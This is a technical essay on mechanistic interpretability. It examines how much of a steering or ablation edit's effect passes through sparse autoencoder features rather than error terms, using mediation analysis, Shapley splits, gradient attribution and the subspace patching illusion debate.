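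In one of their examples, an activation consists of two numbers that are always equal, and the output depends only on the second. A probe, here a linear model that predicts the output from the first number alone, is perfectly accurate. It implies that raising the first number by 1 will raise the output by 1, but raising that number alone does not change the output.

More generally, ordinary prompts show how the output changes only along the directions in which their activations differ. Adding a term to the later computation that depends only on the other directions would leave the outputs on all these prompts the same. But if an edit moves activations along those other directions, the added term could give it any effect. A score computed only from the observed activations and outputs therefore cannot determine the size of that edit's effect, or even its sign.

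Guo and colleagues also measured how much of real steering edits lies outside the span of the observed activation differences. In the median case, it was about 99.9% of the average edit's length. But they compared prompts only within groups that shared a task, an answer and a length, and no group had more than eleven prompts. Eleven activations can differ in at most ten independent directions, while a GPT-2 activation has 768 dimensions for each token, so almost any edit would lie mostly outside the span. The result therefore shows that the argument applies to these small groups, but not that steering would leave the span of a large collection of text.

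Researchers can compute gradients inside the model, so they don't have to rely on correlations. Guo and colleagues tested this on GPT-2, two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B, with tasks such as naming capitals and adding numbers. When they removed single features and kept the error term, gradients correctly predicted whether the answer would become more or less likely in 91–97% of the cases where the removal had any effect, compared with 17–35% for probes.

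The figure for probes is below 50% partly because the scoring counted a prediction of no change as wrong. The probes read only the last token, so they predicted no change for features that were active only on earlier tokens. This is still a failure of the probes, because removing those features did change the answer.

Gradients become less reliable for large edits. When the researchers steered by as much as a feature's highest observed strength, the gradient nearly always had the right sign. At five times that strength, its prediction was usually off by more than half. In a different model, Templeton and colleagues held the Golden Gate Bridge feature at ten times its maximum, so a gradient would probably have predicted the result poorly.

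*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (Xie and Al-Moubayed, 2026) reports a result that is compatible with that of Guo and colleagues, although the two seem to conflict. Xie and Al-Moubayed steered 116 features of GPT-2 small, one at a time, and measured whether the model moved towards "wonderful" or "awful". The weights of a linear probe predicted the direction fairly well (rank correlation 0.41), while gradient-based scores had a correlation close to zero. Those scores came from the gradients of the probe, whereas Guo and colleagues took gradients through the language model itself. Together, the results suggest that probe weights can be informative for some tasks.

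Xie and Al-Moubayed also found that attribution methods can agree with each other without being right. On a second, nonlinear probe, three methods ranked the features similarly, with correlations of 0.42 to 0.80, but none correlated above 0.28 with the measured effect sizes.

Even an accurate gradient is only a prediction of an edit's effect. It adds up the influence of everything in the later layers, named or not, so measuring how much of the effect passes through named features requires tracing the edit through those layers.

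### How one feature's effect varies between prompts

A feature can matter a lot for a task without having the same effect each time. Hoang and colleagues studied three SAEs for one layer of Gemma-2-2B, each with about 65,000 features. They looked for features active throughout a task, such as copying a word from earlier in the prompt or applying a made-up rule. In one task, the model had to give the label for certain trigger words. On examples the model had originally got right, removing nine features reduced accuracy from 100% to 18.4%. Removing nine other features with similar activity left accuracy at 93.6% on average.

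They then removed one feature at a time in up to 64 contexts and compared the changes in the model's logits, the scores it converts into probabilities for the next token. If a feature worked like a simple control, the changes would all point in the same direction. They did so in only three of 239 cases from the copying and rule-following tasks. In another three, the changes stayed within a few dimensions. The changes were diffuse in 74 cases, and the other 159 cases fitted none of the patterns the researchers tested for.

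Features connected with facts about cities and countries had more structure. Depending on the SAE, between 14% and 36% of those with enough data had effects that varied mainly within a few dimensions. But only 25 of 10,632 had effects in a single consistent direction.

A feature's label can explain its effects even when they vary across prompts. A feature that helps the model copy a word should make "apple" more likely on one prompt and "car" on another, and the label "copies the earlier word" would predict both. The effects are unexplained when the label gives a reader no way to tell which change will occur. The spread of the effects doesn't distinguish these cases, so researchers would need to test whether someone who knows the label can predict the effect on a new prompt. These effects also come from runs without the error term, and they might be more or less consistent with it included.

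### Side effects and combinations of features

Duan measured the consistency and side effects of steering for 300 features in each of four models, using contexts where the feature was naturally active and contexts where it wasn't. The stability score is the average absolute cosine similarity between the change in logits on each context and the mean change. A score of 1 means that all the changes lie along one line. The collateral score is the number of features in a later layer that change noticeably, relative to the size of the effect on the output.

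Duan then tried to predict which features would steer cleanly, using properties known before any steering, such as how close a feature's direction is to others in the dictionary. The table compares the features predicted to steer most and least cleanly, in groups of 25 to 32, on new text.

| Model | Stability, best predictions | Stability, worst predictions | Collateral, best predictions | Collateral, worst predictions |
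|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.610 | 0.538 | 3.49 | 4.01 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.879 | 0.803 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.174 | 0.214 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.21 | 0.28 |

The predictions improved both the stability and collateral scores in GPT-2, but only stability in Pythia and only collateral in the two larger models. The other differences could be due to chance. The most useful property differed between models, so there is no general rule yet for picking a clean feature.

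The low stability in the larger models matters more here. Even the features with the best predictions scored only about 0.2, so their effects on different texts had little in common. Model size may not be the cause, since the four models also had different kinds of SAE and Duan steered them at different depths. The collateral score counts only changes in the later layer's features, so it misses any side effect that falls into that layer's error term.

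Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, tested whether the effects of changing several features simply add up. They removed many combinations of the 16 strongest features on each prompt, keeping the error term fixed. They then fitted an additive model, which gives each feature one effect and sums them, and used it to rank combinations not used in the fitting. Its ranking was nearly perfect, with an average correlation of 0.978 over 18 pairings of a model and a task.

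Adding up effects worked better for SAE features than for other directions in the same part of the activation. For subject–verb agreement in Mistral-7B, it left 2% of the variation unexplained with SAE features and 12% with randomly rotated directions. SAE features did better in all 18 comparisons, which is some evidence that they are better units for describing an intervention than arbitrary directions.

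The effects of steering were harder to predict than those of removal. Ma and colleagues added combinations of 16 published steering directions to Llama-3.1 8B and measured its overall response on 1,400 exam questions. Summing the individual effects left 64% of the variation unexplained, and the predicted ranking of new combinations had a correlation of only 0.587 with the true ranking. Accounting for interactions between pairs reduced the unexplained variation to 39% and raised the correlation to 0.779. So a team that tests each steering direction separately could still mispredict the effect of a combination, even though it knows exactly what it is adding.

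### Steering only when reconstruction is good

If a large error term makes an edit unreliable, a system could skip the edit whenever the SAE reconstructs an input badly. Chatzoudis and colleagues built such a gate for CLIP. Their method strengthens all the active features of an image at once and adds the change to the original activation:

x′ = x + α(x̂ − b) = x + α(x − b) − αε

Here α sets the steering strength, and b is the SAE's bias, which is close to the average activation μ. The method then scales the result back to the original length. Apart from the last term, the edit moves the image's activation further from the average, which exaggerates whatever is distinctive about the image.

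The gate uses the fraction of variance unexplained for the single input, FVU = ‖ε‖² / ‖x − μ‖², where ‖ ‖ means length. The researchers prove that the last term has length

α × √FVU × ‖x − μ‖

This follows from the definition of FVU, since the expression equals α‖ε‖. The average FVU was about 0.21 on one of the datasets where steering worked well. An input with that FVU has an error term whose length is 46% of the input's distance from the mean.

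The result therefore guarantees that, before the rescaling, the edit is within a known distance of α(x − b). It doesn't limit how much the model's answer changes, because an error term of a given length can have a large effect or none. It also doesn't support the feature labels, because with a perfect reconstruction the edit would be exactly α(x − b), which can be computed, at least approximately, from the average activation without an SAE.

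The researchers tested the gate with one SAE trained on three image datasets. They set the threshold without labels, so that 95% of the training images from two of those datasets would pass. The table gives CLIP's accuracy in percent on five of the nine datasets they tried.

| Dataset | No steering | Always steering | With the gate | Share of images steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 61.07 | 64.63 | 64.62 | 99.97% |
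| Aircraft | 24.87 | 18.57 | 24.87 | 0.00% |
| SUN | 51.79 | 45.78 | 51.80 | 0.49% |
| Caltech101 | 78.53 | 79.72 | 78.52 | 5.51% |
| EuroSAT | 31.61 | 30.76 | 31.39 | 63.15% |

On Aircraft and SUN, where steering did serious harm, the gate prevented that harm by almost never steering. It also blocked most edits on Caltech101, where steering would have helped slightly. The gate did worst on EuroSAT, a collection of satellite images. With the strictest threshold, it still steered 54% of the images, and accuracy fell to 30.39%, lower than when the method steered every image. The images that the SAE reconstructed well were not the ones that were safe to steer.

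Ma and colleagues found a similar mismatch in a language model. They compared six SAEs at the same place in Gemma-3 1B and checked whether poor reconstruction correlated with errors in predicting the joint effect of several features. The correlations were all near zero, between −0.11 and 0.03. A gate based on reconstruction can detect inputs unlike the SAE's training data, but it can also let through edits with unpredictable effects.

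## Measuring how much of an effect travels outside the named features

To measure how much of an edit's effect passes through named features, researchers have to run the model several times, changing the features and the error term separately.

### Choosing a complete cut

Measuring at the edit site would be pointless when the edit keeps the error term. Such an edit leaves ε unchanged there, so the share of the effect outside the named features is zero by construction, whatever happens later. In *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments* (2026), the reconstruction and the error term cancel out of the steering formula, so the code doesn't need to compute either.

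The effect has to be measured at a later point, across a set of internal variables through which all influence from the edit to the output must pass. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) calls such a set a complete cut, provided no variable in it is downstream of another. One example is the residual stream at a single layer, written at every token as SAE features plus error terms, because later layers get all their information from it.

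The output of a single MLP is not a complete cut, because the residual stream also carries information around the MLP. The last token's activation is usually not one either, because attention in later layers can still bring in information from earlier tokens. Xie and Al-Moubayed had a related mismatch between scoring features at the last token and steering at every token, so they added a test that steered only at the last token. Duan steered Gemma-2-2B at layer 12 and correctly measured the side effects at a later layer, layer 16, but a complete cut there would also include the error terms.

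Long answers also make the effect harder to measure, because each token the model writes becomes part of its next input and activations at later tokens therefore depend on activations at earlier ones. It's simpler to measure the output at one fixed position, for example as the difference between two logits for the next token.

### Four runs of the model

Let f₀ and e₀ be the features and error terms at the cut in the unedited run, and f₁ and e₁ those in the edited run. F(f, e) is the output measure when the later layers receive the activation rebuilt from f and e. F(f₀, e₀) and F(f₁, e₁) must match the two ordinary runs exactly, which is a useful check on the code. Two more runs combine the new features with the old error terms and the old features with the new error terms. Together, the four runs give

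T = F(f₁, e₁) − F(f₀, e₀)  (total effect)

A = F(f₁, e₀) − F(f₀, e₀)  (feature-only effect)

B = F(f₀, e₁) − F(f₀, e₀)  (error-only effect)

T − A − B  (interaction)

The interaction is the part of the effect that appears only when both change together. It can also be negative.

Suppose T = 10, A = 6 and B = 1, so the interaction is 3. (The function F = 6f + e + 3fe gives these numbers if f and e both go from 0 to 1.) The outside share depends on how much of the interaction we count as outside the named features.

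| Interaction charged to | Features | Error terms | Outside share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features | 9 | 1 | 10% |
| Error terms | 6 | 4 | 40% |
| Both equally | 7.5 | 2.5 | 25% |

The 10% is the fraction of the effect that the error terms produce on their own, B/T. The 40% is the fraction that disappears if the error terms are held at their original values, (T − A)/T. Someone who says the edit works through named features should report the 40%, because that much of the effect depends on an unexplained change in the error terms.

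But the fraction that disappears can also understate the role of the error terms. Suppose either change alone is enough for the full effect, so that T, A and B are all 10 and the interaction is −10. Holding the error terms fixed then leaves the effect intact, so the outside share is 0%, even though the error terms could have produced the whole effect by themselves. Publishing A, B and T lets readers see both possibilities.

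Three related measures describe how a model produces its outputs, not how an edit changes them: circuit faithfulness, the Sidechannel Independence Score for concept bottleneck models, and the Concept Contribution score for the language model Steerling-8B.

### Direct and indirect effects

Statisticians study this kind of problem with causal mediation analysis, which divides the effect of a cause according to the route it takes. Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, discusses a drug that causes headaches, which lead patients to take aspirin. The aspirin may affect the disease or change how well the drug works.

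The natural direct effect is how much patients improve if they get the drug but take only as much aspirin as they would have without it. The natural indirect effect is how much they improve if they don't get the drug but take as much aspirin as they would have with it. If the edit corresponds to the drug and the change in the error terms corresponds to the aspirin, then A is the natural direct effect and B is the natural indirect effect.

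These quantities are hard to estimate in medicine because doctors can rarely test the same patient both with and without treatment, but researchers can easily run a model twice on the same prompt. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) therefore proposes mediation analysis as a common framework for causal research on neural networks.

Pearl shows that the direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect in linear models, but not in general. However, the total effect always equals the indirect effect minus the direct effect of the reverse change. In the worked case, the reverse change starts from the edited run and returns the features to f₀ while keeping e₁. The output falls from 10 to 1, a direct effect of −9. The indirect effect is 1, so the total effect is 1 − (−9) = 10.

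The two outside shares in the worked case, 1 and 4, correspond to the established "pure" and "total" indirect effects. *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018) explains that the pure indirect effect leaves out the interaction, while the total indirect effect includes it. *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* gives the formula for a separate "mediated interaction", which equals T − A − B. According to *Testing Pre-trained Language Models' Understanding of Distributivity via Causal Mediation Analysis* (2022), earlier work on language models used the pure version, so its direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect only if the model is linear.

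Sometimes the interaction is the whole effect. *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* retells an example in which a drug activates a protein and then needs that protein to attack the disease. Neither does anything without the other, so both natural effects are zero. Singal and Michailidis (2024), in *Axiomatic effect propagation in structural causal models*, give the mathematical equivalent, an output that is the product of two variables that both go from 0 to 1. If one variable is a named feature and the other is an error term, the outside share is either 0% or 100%.

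The size of the interaction also depends on the output measure. Suppose an answer's probability is 1% without the edit, 2% with only the features changed, 3% with only the error terms changed and 6% with both changed. In percentage points, T = 5, A = 1 and B = 2, so the outside share is 40% or 80%. In log probabilities, the two separate effects add up to the total, and the outside share is 61% either way. Researchers should therefore choose the output measure before they see the results.

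### Splitting the interaction with Shapley values

The 25% in the table is the error terms' share under Shapley allocation, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors. Each contributor's share is the average amount it adds across every possible order of switching the contributors on. With two contributors there are only two orders. The error terms add 1 if they change before the features and 4 if they change after them, an average of 2.5. The features add 9 or 6 in the same two orders, an average of 7.5. The two averages always add up to T.

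The method works for more than two groups, such as labelled features, unlabelled features and error terms, but each added group doubles the number of runs. *Estimating Treatment Effects Through Intermediate-Event Pathways with Multi-State Data* (2026), a medical statistics paper, needed 2⁷ = 128 combinations for seven groups.

Shapley shares fairly divide credit for something that has already happened, but they may not predict the effect of changing one contributor. Singal and Michailidis discuss 100 fishermen who all overfish a lake in which ten overfishers would be enough to kill all the fish. Each gets 1/100 of the blame, although the fish would still have died if any one of them had stopped. *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention* (2026) likewise separates attributing a single prediction from estimating causal effects. An auditor who wants to know whether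 an edit would still work without the change in the error terms therefore needs A rather than the Shapley share.

### The gradient version

For very small edits there is no interaction to divide. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* considers an output measure L and a steering strength s. On a complete cut, the chain rule gives

∂L/∂s = Σ (∂L/∂aᵢ)(∂aᵢ/∂s) + Σ (∂L/∂x)(∂ε/∂s)

where the first sum covers all the features at all tokens and the second covers the error terms at all tokens. Each product combines how strongly steering changes something with how strongly the output responds to that change. The paper calls this product steering attribution. Both factors are necessary, because a feature can respond strongly to steering without affecting the output, or affect the output without responding to steering.

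The two sums add up exactly to the rate at which the output changes. *Cumulative Natural Direct and Indirect Effects for Causal Mediation Analysis* (2026) calls the average of this rate over a population the local total effect. Researchers can check this total by estimating the rate without gradients. Guo and colleagues, for example, steered by a quarter of a standard deviation in each direction and divided the difference in output by the distance between the two points.

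Most real edits are too large to measure accurately with a single gradient, because the error terms' share can change as the edit grows. In the worked case, if f and e both rise in step with s, the error terms account for 1/7 (14%) of the rate of change at the start and 4/13 (31%) at the end. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* therefore adds up the contributions over the whole range from no steering to full strength and divides by the total change in L.

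In the worked case, this gives an outside share of 25%, which matches the Shapley value because f and e rise at the same rate. If the error terms grew with the square of the strength instead, the four runs would give the same results, but the integrated share would be 30%. This is because the integrated share also depends on the effects at intermediate strengths, while the four runs compare only the start and end points.

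The calculation takes the equivalent of about four forward runs of the model at each steering strength, regardless of the number of features. The second sum is the error terms' contribution, and reporting it would take little extra work. But the paper's totals for each layer combine the contributions of the error terms and the features, and its graphs contain only feature nodes, so neither shows how much of the steering effect the error terms carried.

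### The swap experiment on Gemma3-27B

The same paper measures how much of a steering effect lies outside one direction. The researchers injected concepts into Gemma3-27B by adding a vector for a word such as "bread" to the residual stream, then asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. Without an injection, the model never reported one. Of 500 injected concepts, it detected 242 at least 32% of the time.

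The direction between the average vectors of these two groups seems related to confidence. It makes words like "facts" and "knowledge" more likely, and words like "confused" and "ambiguous" less likely. If detection depended only on this direction, swapping the concepts' positions along it would also swap their detection rates. The researchers tested this by swapping each concept's position with that of a random concept from the opposite group. They also kept each concept's position along the direction and replaced everything else in its vector.

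| Concepts | Original detection rate | One direction replaced | Everything else replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Often detected | 66.1% | 39.0% | 44.4% |
| Rarely detected | 8.8% | 34.2% | 32.8% |

The direction and the rest of the vector therefore matter about equally. The paper doesn't report the share of the effect that lies outside the direction, but it can be estimated from the detection rates. Replacing an entire vector with one from the other group should change detection by 57.3 points, the difference between the two original rates. For the often-detected concepts, replacing the direction accounts for 27.1 points and replacing the rest accounts for 21.7. The outside share is therefore 38% if it is measured by replacing the rest, or 53% if it is everything the direction doesn't account for. For the rarely detected concepts, the two estimates are 42% and 56%.

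These estimates are rough. Both rows of the table contain the same two kinds of mixture, so each kind should have a similar detection rate in both rows. But vectors that combined a rarely detected concept's position on the direction with an often-detected concept's remainder had a detection rate of 39.0% in one test and 32.8% in the other. The opposite mixture had rates of 44.4% and 34.2%.

In this experiment, the outside part is everything at right angles to one direction, which includes far more than an SAE's error term. The experiment also splits the edit itself, so it can't show what happens in later layers. But it is evidence against describing the injections as a change in confidence, even if "confidence" is the right label for the direction.

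In another test that supports this, the researchers took pairs of often-detected concepts, subtracted one concept's vector from the other's, and steered with the result in both directions. The model detected both the steering vector and its opposite in 23.3% of the pairs. If a single linear direction were responsible, at most one of the two could have triggered detection.

### Two explanations of the same steering effect

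The researchers then looked for transcoder features in the later layers that explain detection. "Gate" features promote the answer "no", and steering suppresses them. "Evidence carriers" are features in earlier layers that respond to the injection and suppress the gates. The researchers tested both groups by giving the features their steered values in an unsteered run and their unsteered values in a steered run. Since unsteered detection is 0%, these are the runs needed for A and B.

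| Features treated as the explanation | Detection with steering (T) | Only these features changed (A) | Only the rest changed (B) | Outside share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 200 gates | 39.5% | 25.1% | 10.1% | 26% or 36% |
| About 441,000 evidence carriers | 38.6% | 10.5% | 13.8% | 36% or 73% |

"Outside" now means everything except the listed features, so it includes other features as well as error terms. The groups also extend over several layers, so they aren't complete cuts. Even so, the table shows how much the choice of experiment can matter. Removing the evidence carriers' response to steering suggests that they account for 64% of the effect, while inserting that response into unsteered runs suggests 27%.

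The gates are a much better explanation because there are far fewer of them, they account for more of the effect, and the two experiments nearly agree.

### Effects that leave the named features and return

The outside share can differ from layer to layer. Suppose someone edits a feature at layer 12, and the change passes through an error term at layer 14 before reaching a named feature at layer 16. The outside share is 0% at layer 12, 100% at layer 14 and 0% at layer 16. A similar pattern appeared in the experiments on verb agreement in Gemma-2 2B, where information about the subject passed through error terms before it reached named features around layer 19.

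Measuring at several layers and reporting the highest unexplained share helps, but it can still understate how much of the effect is unexplained. If half of the effect passes through the error term at layer 14 and the other half through the error term at layer 15, the highest share is 50%, although all of the effect was unexplained at some point.

A stricter test simultaneously holds the error terms in all later layers at their unedited values and lets only the features respond. The remaining effect travels only through named features. Pearl calls this a path-specific effect and defines it by blocking the other paths.

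Other methods trace credit through the whole network. *Shapley Flow* (2020) assigns credit to the arrows of a causal graph, and the recursive Shapley value of Singal and Michailidis ensures that the credit entering each intermediate node equals the credit leaving it. These methods would show how much of an effect passes through each error node. Exact calculation is impractical for a graph with many nodes, so Singal and Michailidis estimate the values by random sampling.

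### The choice of reference value

In the four-run protocol, the reference value for an error term is its value on the same prompt without the edit. If researchers remove the error term instead, they have to choose what to replace it with, and that choice can change the result severalfold.

Besides zero and the mean, researchers often use a resampled value, taken from another randomly chosen input. Like the mean, it keeps the activation closer to normal than zero does. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) points out that mean and resampled values remove only the information that varies between inputs and keep what the inputs share. This is better for measuring the outside share, because a constant part of the error term doesn't contribute to a change.

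*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) distinguishes two reasons why performance drops after an ablation: deletion, where the model loses information it needs, and spoofing, where the replacement value gives it misleading information. For example, if an error term represents the name "Mary" and a researcher replaces it with one that represents "John", the model may answer confidently about the wrong person. To reduce spoofing, Li and Janson search for the constant value that harms the model's predictions least.

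They tested this on GPT-2 small with sentences in which, for instance, Mary and John go to a store and Mary gives an apple to someone. The model should complete this sentence with "John". For the median component, the best constant did only 11.1% as much harm as zero ablation, 33.0% as much as mean ablation and 17.7% as much as resampling, so most of the harm measured by the usual methods was spoofing.

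The best constant gives the smallest loss of any replacement that doesn't depend on the input, so it is a useful lower limit on how much the component matters. But it isn't neutral, because a constant can also help the model, for example by favouring an answer that is common in the test set.

Resampling is also noisy. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) used values from 15 other prompts for each ablation. On average, these replacements removed almost all of the component's contribution, but individual results varied widely, so a single resampled run is weak evidence.

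### Hybrid states

The two mixed runs put the model into states it may never reach by itself. An edited feature normally comes with a particular change in the error term, and F(f₁, e₀) includes the edited feature without that change.

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show why this is hard to avoid. Suppose all natural activations lie within a circle of radius 1. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both on its edge, but combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle, about 1.41 from its centre. They prove that the same thing eventually happens with any shape except a rectangle aligned with the axes, or its equivalent in more dimensions. In real models, they found that activations after three kinds of intervention, including SAE reconstruction,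 differed measurably from natural ones.

An unnatural activation can be harmless if its unusual part doesn't affect later layers. It can also activate parts of the model that play no role in normal runs. In that case, the mixed run may produce the expected answer by a different mechanism, or change behaviour that the test doesn't measure.

*reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models, checks for this automatically. It measures how far a patched activation is from the average, adjusted for how much natural activations vary in each direction, and flags any activation with a distance above 2. It treats a flagged activation as a problem if the patch had at least 10% of the original effect. The threshold of 2 looks too low for activations with many dimensions. For a normally distributed activation with 768 dimensions, the typical distance is about 28, so nearly every natural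 activation would be flagged. Setting the threshold from the distances of natural activations would be better. The 10% rule also can't separate real effects from artificial ones, since a genuine effect through the error term could be just as large.

The edited run needs the same check, because strong steering can produce an unnatural activation. If the edited run is normal but the mixed runs are not, A and B are less trustworthy than T. If the output jumps suddenly halfway through moving the error terms from e₀ to e₁ in small steps, that would suggest the mixture has triggered something unusual. Another control replaces the change in the error terms with the difference between the error terms of two unrelated prompts, scaled to the same length. If this has the same effect as the real change, B may reflect general disruption.

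### Self-repair

Models can also compensate for an ablation. McGrath and colleagues studied a language model with 7 billion parameters as it completed factual statements. For each layer, they measured its direct contribution to the answer and how much support for the answer dropped when they ablated the layer. They expected the drop to be at least as large as the direct contribution, because ablating a layer might also disrupt later ones. For most prompts and layers, the drop was smaller. After they ablated one attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more than before, and some late MLPs that normally push against the answer did so less strongly.

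*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found the same in individual attention heads, the separate units that make up an attention layer. When the researchers ablated heads in later layers of Pythia-1B, the model partly compensated for the loss of many of them.

In the four-run protocol, later layers may compensate for the missing change in the error terms. This self-repair makes A too high as a measure of what the features normally do, and makes the outside share based on T − A too low. The bias matters for claims about which route the effect normally takes, but self-repair is a legitimate part of the answer when the question is whether the edit would still work without the unexplained change.

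The control is to record how much each later layer contributes to the output in all four runs, as McGrath and colleagues did before and after ablation. If a layer contributes more in the mixed run than in either ordinary run, it is probably compensating.

### Effects that cancel and small denominators

The features and error terms can push the output in opposite directions. If the features contribute A = 6, the error terms contribute B = −5, and there is no interaction, the total effect is T = 1, so the features' share is 600% and the outside share is −500%. Shellenberger (2024), in teaching slides on mediation analysis, warns that percentages make no sense in such cases.

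Ignoring the signs and dividing 5 by 11 gives 45%, which reasonably indicates how active the error terms are but is not a share of the total effect. *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators* makes a similar objection to a method that divides each path's effect by a sum that may not equal the total.

Effects can also cancel between prompts. If the error terms add 5 on half the prompts and subtract 5 on the other half, the average of B is zero, even though the error terms change every answer. Reporting the average absolute value of B reveals these effects.

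Even when nothing cancels, a small total effect makes the share unstable. Suppose T = 10 and B = 1 on one prompt, and T = 0.1 and B = 0.5 on another. The shares are 10% and 500%, which average 255%. Adding the effects before dividing gives 1.5/10.1, or 15%. Circuit faithfulness has the same weakness, which is why the AI Safety Camp team had to exclude prompts with small denominators. Excluding prompts is reasonable if researchers set the minimum in advance and report how many prompts they removed. If the edit has almost no effect on average, they should report A and B in the original units instead of a percentage.

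### What to report

A report on an intervention should let readers recalculate the outside share and judge how far to trust it. This requires

- the edit, including its strength, the tokens it changes and whether it keeps the error term
- the output measure, and the layers used as complete cuts
- the average results of all four runs in their original units, with confidence intervals
- the outside share with the interaction charged to the features and to the error terms, and the Shapley value if a single number is necessary
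- the spread of A and B across prompts, and the number of prompts excluded
- the reference values for any ablation, and the results of the checks for unnatural activations and self-repair

Anyone reporting the outside share should also specify which features they count as named. The feature-only effect A includes every feature in the dictionary, even those with poor labels or none. In the worked case, if labelled features account for only 4 of the 6 units in A, an outside share of 40% understates what remains unexplained. Counting the unlabelled features as outside would raise the share to 60%.

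## Edits that work by a different path from the one named

Measuring the outside share shows which variables carry an edit's effect, but not whether the model ordinarily uses those variables as their labels suggest. An edit can produce exactly the predicted change in behaviour through a path the model never uses without the edit.

### The subspace patching illusion

Researchers often patch only one direction of an activation. They choose a direction v of length 1, run the model on a source input, and copy over how far the source activation extends along v. Everything at right angles to v stays the same. If x is the original activation and s is the source activation, the result is

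x′ = x + (v·s − v·x)v

where v·x is the distance of x along v. If the output then changes as though the concept had changed, people usually conclude that v represents the concept. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show that this conclusion can be wrong.

An example with a two-number activation shows why. Suppose the first number is 1 when a concept is present and −1 when it is absent, but no later layer uses it. The second number is always 0, but if it changed, the output would equal its new value. Makelov and colleagues call the first direction disconnected and the second dormant. The activation is (1, 0) with the concept and (−1, 0) without it, and the output is 0 either way.

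A researcher now patches from (−1, 0) into (1, 0) along v = (1, 1)/√2. The components of the two activations along v are −1/√2 and 1/√2, so the patch adds −√2 × v = (−1, −1) to (1, 0), giving (0, −1). The table compares this with other patches between the same two runs.

| What the patch copies | New activation | Output |
|---|---|---|
| First number | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| Second number | (1, 0) | 0 |
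| Direction (1, 1)/√2 | (0, −1) | −1 |
| Direction (1, −1)/√2 | (0, 1) | 1 |
| Whole activation | (−1, 0) | 0 |

The diagonal patch takes a difference in a number that has no effect on the output and writes it into a number that is the same for every input. Someone who saw only the third row would think they had found the concept. Copying everything leaves the output unchanged (last row), because the two diagonal directions have opposite effects. One could say either that this part of the model plays no role or that it holds two signals that always cancel.

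Real models have many dimensions where this could happen. Each MLP in GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons but writes only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the neurons' activity don't affect the MLP's output. Makelov and colleagues expect to find illusory directions in most MLPs between a component that writes a signal and a later one that reads it.

### A test on GPT-2 small

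Their main example is the kind of sentence Li and Janson used to test ablations. Mary and John go to a store, John gives someone a bottle of milk, and the model should name Mary as the recipient. Earlier research had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 record whether the repeated name came first or second, and that heads in layers 9 to 11 use this to pick the other name. The MLP in layer 8 lies between these two groups of heads but seemed to contribute almost nothing.

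Makelov and colleagues used distributed alignment search (DAS) to look for the record. DAS trains a direction so that patching along it makes the model answer as if the names were swapped. They trained one direction on the neurons of the layer 8 MLP and another on the residual stream just after that layer, then tested both on names and sentences not used in training. The table shows how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the right name over the wrong one, and how often the model gave the wrong name.

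| Patch | MLP: preference lost | MLP: wrong name | Residual stream: preference lost | Residual stream: wrong name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned direction | 46.7% | 4.2% | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Only the part that later components read | 13.5% | 0.2% | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Whole activation | −8% | 0.0% | 123.6% | 54.8% |

(For the residual stream, "later components" means the three heads that do most of the copying of the name.)

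In the MLP, most of the effect depended on the part of the direction that provably can't affect the output by itself. Patching all of its neurons made the right answer slightly more likely. In the residual stream, all three patches had similar effects, as expected if the model stores the information there.

They also repeated the search in an MLP with random weights and added the resulting change to the real layer's output. DAS found a direction with an even stronger effect. A random layer has learned nothing about names, so the effect seems to depend on where the layer is and hardly at all on what it computes.

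### The reply by Wu and colleagues

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), some of whom developed DAS, reject the word "illusion". They regard these directions as a normal part of how networks spread information over many neurons.

Wu and colleagues mainly argue that the test in the table's middle row can reject a correct direction. They use a toy network from the original paper, which turns an input x into the activation (x, 0, x) and computes the output as twice the second number plus the third. The third number carries the signal, so (0, 0, 1) is the correct direction. The part of this direction that affects the output is (0, 0.4, 0.2), and they calculate that patching along this part keeps only 20% of the effect.

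That 20% comes from the length of the vector. The patching formula multiplies by v twice, so the effect scales with the squared length of v, which is 0.2 for (0, 0.4, 0.2). Makelov and colleagues rescale such vectors to length 1 before patching, which makes the effect 100%. (Wu and colleagues mention the rescaling in a footnote but say that it would make the loss larger.) The counterexample therefore fails against the test as Makelov and colleagues ran it. But that test doesn't distinguish the correct direction from the illusory one in this network, (1, 1, 0)/√2, which also keeps 100%. Without rescaling, the illusory direction keeps 40% and the correct one 20%, so the illusory one looks better.

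The toy network may not be enough to determine which direction is illusory. Makelov and colleagues show that rotating its axes makes the illusory direction play the role of the correct one. For GPT-2, they rely on the boundaries between components, because a similar rotation would have to mix an MLP's neurons with the residual stream. They also find it implausible that every MLP along the way contains cancelling signals. The random-weights experiment supports their argument, since a random layer can't have learned such signals.

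Wu and colleagues also object that nothing has been found if the patch changes only 4.2% of the answers of a model that normally gets 91.6% right. Makelov and colleagues reply that several components share the signal, so changing one will rarely flip the answer. The low figure suggests that a careful researcher would not have been fooled in this case, but it doesn't explain why a random layer works so well.

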